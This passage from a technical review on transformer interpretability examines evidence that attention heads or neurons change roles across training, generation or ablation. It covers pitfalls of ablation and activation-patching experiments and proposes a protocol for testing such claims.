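Suppose a head had a single weight and moving it by $v$ raised the loss by $v^2$. Halving the permitted increase in loss would then shrink the range of permitted settings by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda$ would be 1/2. If the loss rose by $v^4$, which is flatter near zero, $\lambda$ would be 1/4. Roughly, a higher $\lambda$ means the head's weights hold more information about the text.

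The researchers estimated this coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer model with no feed-forward layers. Its curve over training was similar for heads that ended up with the same kind of job. In the second layer, it was low for heads that followed simple rules, such as induction, and high for heads that had memorised many common token combinations. Several heads changed jobs during training. At step 8,500, some of the heads that later became induction or previous-token heads were helping to predict simple token combinations.

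The coefficient also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Induction heads 1.6 and 1.7 had nearly identical values on the general training text, but head 1.6 had a higher value on code. Ablating head 1.6 supported this difference, since the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters. This comparison uses one set of weights, so it can reveal specialisation in a frozen model, but it does not show that a head changes role during a text.

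A single number can't identify a head's function, since the head could switch to an equally complex function without changing its coefficient. The estimate also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely midway through training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of heads more than the exact values.

### Damage followed by retraining

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned three small models to label the names of people, places and organisations. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names than to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model. In DistilBERT, the F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data.

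Other neurons began to respond to places. Before the damage, the words that most strongly activated neuron 4148 included "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes they included "Damascus" and "Venezuelan", and after eight they included "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". Lo and colleagues conclude that such neurons combine old and new concepts. They also conclude that neurons which had responded to similar concepts tended to relearn the deleted one, but caution that this relationship is unclear.

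The random-deletion control weakens the idea that recovery depended on moving a particular concept. In DistilGPT2, deleting a random half of the neurons lowered the score from 0.443 to 0.219, while deleting the supposed place-name neurons lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385. Both versions eventually did better than the original, so retraining improved performance on the task whichever neurons were missing.

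Lo and colleagues also report that the concept moved to earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the highly ranked neurons fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's rose from 14% to 20%. The procedure itself caused some of this shift, because the last layer had lost the most neurons and had fewer left to rank.

Retraining gave the surviving neurons new weights, so their recovery is not evidence that the same neurons could take over in a frozen model.

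Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, tried to give new roles to heads that seemed to have none. In BLOOM-1b7, 139 of the 384 heads gave more than half their attention to the first token, much like the dormant heads in other models. Schallon replaced these heads' query, key and value weights with random ones and set their output weights to zero so that they would not disrupt the model at first. He then trained only those heads. After two rounds, 379 heads counted as healthy, compared with 242 originally. When he trained the collapsed heads without first resetting them, none recovered.

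To check whether the training text mattered, Schallon repeated the first round on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, instead of his own selection. All 108 targeted heads recovered in both cases. The effect on prediction was mixed. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower values are better:

| Version of BLOOM-1b7 | C4 texts not used in training | Twelve varied prompts |
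|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.42 | 21.45 |
| Retrained on C4 | 29.30 | 29.59 |
| Retrained on Schallon's selection | 74.11 | 28.76 |

Schallon attributes the worse figures to specialisation in the training text. The improvement on C4 fits that explanation, but any extra training on C4 might have produced it. A fair comparison would train the same number of weights on C4 without resetting the collapsed heads, and Schallon reports no perplexity for such a model. "Healthy" means only that a head attends less to the first token, and nobody ablated the revived heads to find out what they contributed.

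Schallon's explanation for the collapse seems to be backwards. BLOOM lowers attention scores by an amount that grows with distance. He says the collapsed heads have the steepest penalties, but according to the paper's own list, they have the weakest. A weak penalty would make it easier for a head to attend to a distant first token.

The most relevant result for inference is that heads Schallon did not retrain also changed their behavior. Of about 200 such heads outside the affected group, 76 changed the share of attention they gave to the first token by more than five percentage points after training on his selection, and 56 did so after training on C4. As during generation, these heads behaved differently only because their input had changed. Here, the input changed because the retrained heads had new weights and wrote different outputs to the residual stream.

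### Training for reasoning

After pretraining, developers often train a model further to work through problems step by step. *Thinking Sparks!* compares circuits before and after such training and calls a head "emergent" if it appears only in the later circuit. When models learned from written solutions, emergent heads accumulated and most remained. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, heads entered and left the circuit during training, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward.

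Ablations give uneven support to the claim that these heads are responsible for reasoning. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing five to ten emergent heads lowered the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, or one problem in 30. On AIME 2025, the score fell from 26.6% to 16.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the same kind of ablation raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Removing heads that appeared only in the original model's circuit raised it by the same amount.

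The comparison changes the text as well as the weights. The original model's circuit was based on answers with openings like "To determine the molecular", and the reasoning model's circuit on answers with openings like "Okay, so I have this problem". Some emergent heads may therefore help produce a conversational opening, and the original model might have used them too if it had been continuing the same text.

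One experiment in *Thinking Sparks!* keeps the weights fixed. Qwen3-8B can write out its reasoning or skip it, depending on markers in the prompt. The circuits for the two modes overlapped heavily, but the circuit for skipping it included many additional heads. The paper describes these heads as compensating for the missing reasoning. Zeroing some of them lowered the model's score on one math competition, AMC, from 67.4% to 61.4%, but raised its score on another, AIME 2024, from 30.0% to 36.6%. When given many attempts at each problem, the intact model did slightly better.

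This is evidence that a prompt can bring additional heads into use without training. It isn't evidence of takeover, because the experiment doesn't show the extra heads doing what other heads did in the reasoning mode. Starting a long chain of reasoning and answering straight away are also different tasks.

### Models that update weights while running

Some architectures do change their weights during inference. Yu Sun and colleagues' test-time training layers, from 2024, use gradient descent to update part of the model as it processes a text. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, build on that work with a model that has a separate long-term memory. The memory is a small feed-forward network, $M$, whose weights change as the model reads. For each token, fixed matrices compute a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the memory learns to return the value when given the key:

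$$\ell_t = \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell_t, \qquad M_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\, M_{t-1} + S_t$$

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient $\nabla \ell_t$ "surprise", and it is large when the memory returns the wrong value. The step size is $\theta_t$, $\eta_t$ determines how much of the previous update carries over, and $\alpha_t$ determines how much the memory forgets. All three depend on the current token.

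As an invented example, suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0 and multiplies its input. A token arrives with key 1 and value 2. The gradient is 2 × (0 − 2) × 1 = −4, so with a step size of 0.25 and no carry-over or forgetting, the memory becomes 1. An input of 3 produced 0 before the update and now produces 3.

An ordinary feed-forward layer could not do this. The update also differs from the implied weight changes in theories of in-context learning, because the software stores the new weights and uses them for later tokens.

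Even so, the memory can keep the same role when its rule changes. Its job throughout is to return the value that belongs with a key, and reading more text changes which pairs it has stored. The rest of the model, including the matrices that compute keys and values, keeps its trained weights during inference. One could also treat the memory's current weights as part of the input, like stored keys and values, and then the system's overall rule would stay fixed.

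A Titans model could still acquire a new role during inference if its updates changed what the memory does and not only what it stores. That would be little evidence about ordinary transformers. Behrouz and colleagues tested how well their models predicted and recalled text, but not whether the memory's function changed. Their models had at most 760 million parameters. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the results were difficult to reproduce because the original paper was published without code and left several design choices unclear.

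## What an experiment must show to establish a change of role

In a model whose weights stay fixed, researchers can detect a change of role only by comparing what a component contributes on two tasks, at two tokens, or before and after damage. They usually measure the contribution by ablating the component or by "patching" it, which means copying its activity from one run into another. Either intervention can itself create the difference they are looking for.

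### Interventions that create unfamiliar states

An altered model may behave oddly because the change put it in a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal activity of two neurons always lies within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and one run gives (1, 0) while another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle. They prove that patching single neurons will eventually produce activity outside the normal region unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the neurons. In practice, three common intervention methods all moved activations away from their normal distribution.

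Such a departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary text leaves inactive. If head B starts to contribute after an experimenter removes head A, B may be reacting to an unusual residual stream rather than replacing A. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. A disturbance that cancels out before the output doesn't affect a claim about the model's answer, but it could invalidate a claim about what an intermediate head was doing.

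One can check for unfamiliar states, though the threshold needs care. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a component's normal activations and measures how far a patched activation $a$ lies from them:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

By default, the detector flags any activation whose distance $D$ is above 2. That threshold is sensible for a single number, where it means two standard deviations, but $D$ grows with the number of dimensions. If a head's output has 64 dimensions and follows a normal distribution, $D$ is typically about 8, so the default would flag almost every activation from ordinary text. It would be better to base the threshold on the distances of unaltered activations on fresh text. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gives a pretrained model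 extra pathways that have no effect on the test prompts. This creates known cases of an intervention that succeeds by the wrong route, which researchers can use to test such detectors.

### The ablation partly defines the task

Two ablations can give different results for the same component, even if neither causes strange behaviour, because they remove different information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head uses the direct connection from the input only to identify positions. Zero ablation of this connection destroys that information, but resampling it from another text has no effect, because each position has the same label in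 every text.

The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Both results are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. Similarly, in prompts about Mary and John, zero ablation removes whatever leads the model to produce a name, while mean ablation preserves it. A researcher who zero-ablated a head on one task and resampled it on another could easily mistake the difference between methods for a change of role. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which the two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

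Faithfulness scores have the same problem. They measure how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, usually after ablation of everything else. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define such a test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to alter components or the connections between them
- what replacement value to use
- which token positions to alter
- whether to destroy the signal or restore it
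- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed each used a different combination of testing choices. The GPT-2 circuit for the indirect-object task originally scored 87%, but some other combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as connections at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues tested exactly those connections at those positions, the median score was well over 100%.

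A circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model's logit for the right name exceeds its logit for the wrong name by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's differences are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the differences first gives a score of 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Miller and colleagues also found wide variation between real prompts, so a good average doesn't show that the circuit explains any particular answer.

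Better ablations reduce the problem without removing it. Li and Janson compared how different methods rank the components of GPT-2 small by importance. Their reference was a careful but laborious method that replaces a component's output with the output it produces when the names in the sentence are changed. Replacing the output with their optimal constant gave a ranking that correlated with the reference at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation. However, the best constant depends on the prompts used to find it, so fitting separate constants for the tenth and two-hundredth generated tokens changes the intervention as well as the token.

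### Patching through a dormant pathway

A patch can also produce exactly the predicted answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3$$

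Only $h_3$ carries the signal. Unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero.

Now suppose the input is 1, and we patch in the activity from an input of 5 along a direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$ and not at all in $h_2$. The patch adds half of this difference to each of $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched $h_3$.

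Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction in the eighth feed-forward layer that encoded which of the two names came first, and patched it from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. This reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal, falling from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

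Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test would also reject $h_3$, the unit that actually carries the signal in the small network. They calculate that with the ignored part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8. But they get that figure by leaving the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. Patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remaining part to that length gives an output of 5, so $h_3$ passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because in a network with a single output, the part of any direction that affects the output always points the same way. The small network therefore cannot show whether the test works in a real feed-forward layer, which has hundreds of outputs.

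Wu, Geiger and colleagues also note that patching the direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the preference halfway matters even if the answer stays the same. They are right, but the patch shows only that the layer can influence the answer. Since patching the layer's complete normal activity had almost no such effect, there is little reason to think that the layer performs this role on ordinary prompts.

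### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often infer a change of role from finding different circuits at different tokens or on different prompts. This inference assumes that each behaviour has only one circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), they found 85 circuits that each performed the task perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations as a set of logic gates that fitted its neurons' activity.

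These networks are very different from language models, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations per network when they trained the networks on several tasks at once. But there is evidence of the same problem in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to one behaviour, because many combinations of components add up to nearly the same output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B that write the answer at the same time during a chain of thought. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* finds that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

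In an invented example, four heads, A, B, C and D, each add 2 to the right token's score, and its rival scores 3. Any two of the heads are enough to produce the right answer. If a search for the smallest circuit returns A and B at one token and C and D at the next, the overlap is zero. This could look like a change of role, although all four heads contributed equally both times.

Testing each circuit at the other token would reveal the mistake, since A and B would also work where the search had returned C and D. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran this kind of cross-test on 136 pairs of task variants, including variants that differed in syntax. Circuits from one variant often failed on the other, and for some pairs both circuits failed. Such a failure is better evidence of different mechanisms than low overlap between circuits, though a circuit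 can also fail because the search missed a connection that matters only for the other variant.

### A readable signal in a necessary head

Researchers often describe a head as representing something if they can decode it from the head's output and if removing the head harms the relevant behaviour. Both can be true even if later layers don't use that information from the head. Suppose a head copies all of "7 + 5" to the end of the prompt, and later layers get the two numbers from this head but the operation from another. A simple classifier could read the plus sign from the first head's output, and removing that head would ruin the answer. But changing the plus sign to a minus sign in its output wouldn't change the answer.

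In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested for this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, he found five heads that mattered for adding and subtracting clock times. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on these problems and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Classifiers could read task information from the selected heads. After he removed the leading head, restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage.

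Quirke then copied that head's activity from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the head carried the instruction to add, the copying should have made the answer to the addition problem more likely. The log-probability of that answer rose by 1.209, but the corresponding rise was 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The head had transferred something about the prompt, but not addition specifically. Quirke lists eight representative heads or groups of heads that helped mainly at the prompt's tokens, and all eight failed this test.

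This shows that a head can be necessary and carry a readable signal without passing a direct test of whether it controls the operation. Some of these heads may still represent an operation, because Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and the test may be insensitive when the prompt itself states an operation. A function vector known to carry a task raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for something else.

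Labels from a classifier may not show that a component has changed roles. If a classifier labels a head "copying" at one token and "checking" at another, the difference may only reflect information the head carries about the surrounding text.

### A protocol for one imagined head

In a hypothetical example, a model is solving a word problem that mentions 37 sheep and 52 goats. Head 14.3 (layer 14, head 3) seems to copy "37" from the question at the twelfth token of the answer, and another head, 17.6, seems to copy it at the ninetieth. Head 14.3 also seems to help close brackets in computer code.

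The researchers should define the role before they look at the test results. A suitable definition would be "When the next token is a number from the question, head 14.3 attends to that number and raises its score above those of the other numbers." They should also settle in advance the details that Miller and colleagues list and the measure, such as the logit for "37" minus the logit for "52". Otherwise they could keep adjusting the description or the ablation until a change appeared.

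Researchers should select the heads using one set of problems and measure them on another. Using the same problems for both would exaggerate the change, because the heads that appear to change most do so partly by chance. The new problems should include new wording as well as new numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly recommends combining patching with ablation, testing on families of prompts not used to find the circuit, and patching unrelated states as a control.

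An experiment must vary the context while keeping the operation the same. Researchers could write the beginning of each answer themselves, so that the model needs to copy "37" at tokens 12, 90 and 300. Because later tokens are also further from the question, they should add versions with neutral text between question and answer, so that token 12 is as far from "37" as token 90 normally is. If head 17.6 contributes to the copying in both cases, distance explains the difference in its involvement better than progress through the answer does. They should repeat the measurements on answers the model writes unaided, in case the prepared text changes how it works.

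Graded interventions reveal more than a single removal. Let $h_{37}$ be the head's output on the original problem and $h_{64}$ its output on the same problem with 64 sheep. The researchers can replace the output with

$$h(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,h_{37} + \alpha\,h_{64}$$

and increase $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in small steps. A gradual fall in the score for "37" would fit a head that supplies the number. A sudden change partway would be a reason to check whether the mixture had produced an unfamiliar state. The full replacement also inserts a false number, so they should repeat the experiment with an average output over many numbers. Small values of $\alpha$ may also help distinguish a later component that opposes the head's signal, and whose opposition falls in step with it, from one that responds only to a large loss.

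Each effect needs to be compared with the effect of removing random heads at a similar depth with outputs of a similar size. The comparison should include enough of these heads to show how much an arbitrary removal matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* shows why this is needed, since across six tasks and five models, removing a task's own circuit of heads and feed-forward layers lowered accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but less consistent within a task.

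To control for normalisation, the researchers should calculate each head's direct contribution with the final scaling factor fixed at its value in the intact model, then let the factor vary and report the difference separately. They should also report the score for "37" on its own, because a head could raise "37" relative to "52" just by suppressing "52".

Finally, researchers should repeat these measurements at many generated tokens and on many problems. Measurements from a single answer aren't independent, so each problem should count as one observation. Repeating the measurement at token 12 on new problems shows how much a head's contribution varies when the token position stays the same. When researchers measure the overlap between sets of heads, they should also calculate the maximum overlap that the set sizes allow.

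The table uses invented contributions to the preference for "37", measured in logits:

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Head 14.3 and many others each contribute on the same problems, and no small group can do the copying alone | A small group including 14.3 does nearly all the copying on fresh problems with the other heads ablated |
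| Multiple use | Removing 14.3 harms both copying and bracket closing more than removing matched heads does, and no single description predicts what it does in both | The head matters for only one of them, or one precise description predicts both |
| Shift during generation | Head 14.3 contributes 1.2 at token 12 and 0.1 at token 90, head 17.6 does the reverse, and repeats at one token differ by only 0.2 | Each head contributes about the same at both tokens |
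| Takeover | After 14.3 is removed, 17.6 attends to "37" and its contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.9; holding 17.6 at its old output prevents the recovery | Head 17.6 doesn't change, or the recovery comes from weaker opposition or from normalisation |

Removing heads one at a time isn't enough to test whether a function is spread across several heads, because when two heads do the same job, removing either one can have little effect while the other remains (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). The researchers also need to remove groups of heads, and may need to search for heads that matter only once head 14.3 is gone.

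If the results supported a shift, the researchers would next look for what had changed in the heads' inputs. They could give head 14.3 the query from token 12 while the model processes token 90. If the head started copying "37" again, the change probably lay in what earlier layers had written into the query. The researchers would also have to check whether this patch put the model into unfamiliar states.

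### What depends on architecture and on definitions

Some questions can be answered from the architecture alone. During ordinary generation, head 14.3 applies the same weights at every token. It can't take over from a removed head in layer 17 at the same token, because layer 14 has already run. At later tokens, the removal can affect head 14.3 only by changing the text, because layer 14 receives no output from layer 17.

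Researchers can already test all four claims for narrow functions, such as copying a number, in models whose internal activity they can inspect and alter. Broader functions, such as checking work, are harder to test because a model may use quite different operations each time. Without an agreed way to match these cases, finding different heads active in each would not be evidence of a change of role.

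Other disagreements depend on how a function is defined. Suppose head 14.3 stops copying at token 90 because earlier layers no longer mark "37" as relevant. The head's function has changed if we define it as supplying the number of sheep, but not if we define it as copying whatever earlier layers mark. Both definitions can fit every measurement in the protocol, although the copying rule is more useful if it also predicts what the head will do when the experimenter marks a different number.

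Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept explanations that predict a model's behaviour and help to control it, without requiring that only one be correct. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that posit different entities but predict the same experimental results. If two descriptions of a head predict the same result for every possible intervention, no experiment can show that only one of them describes its real role.
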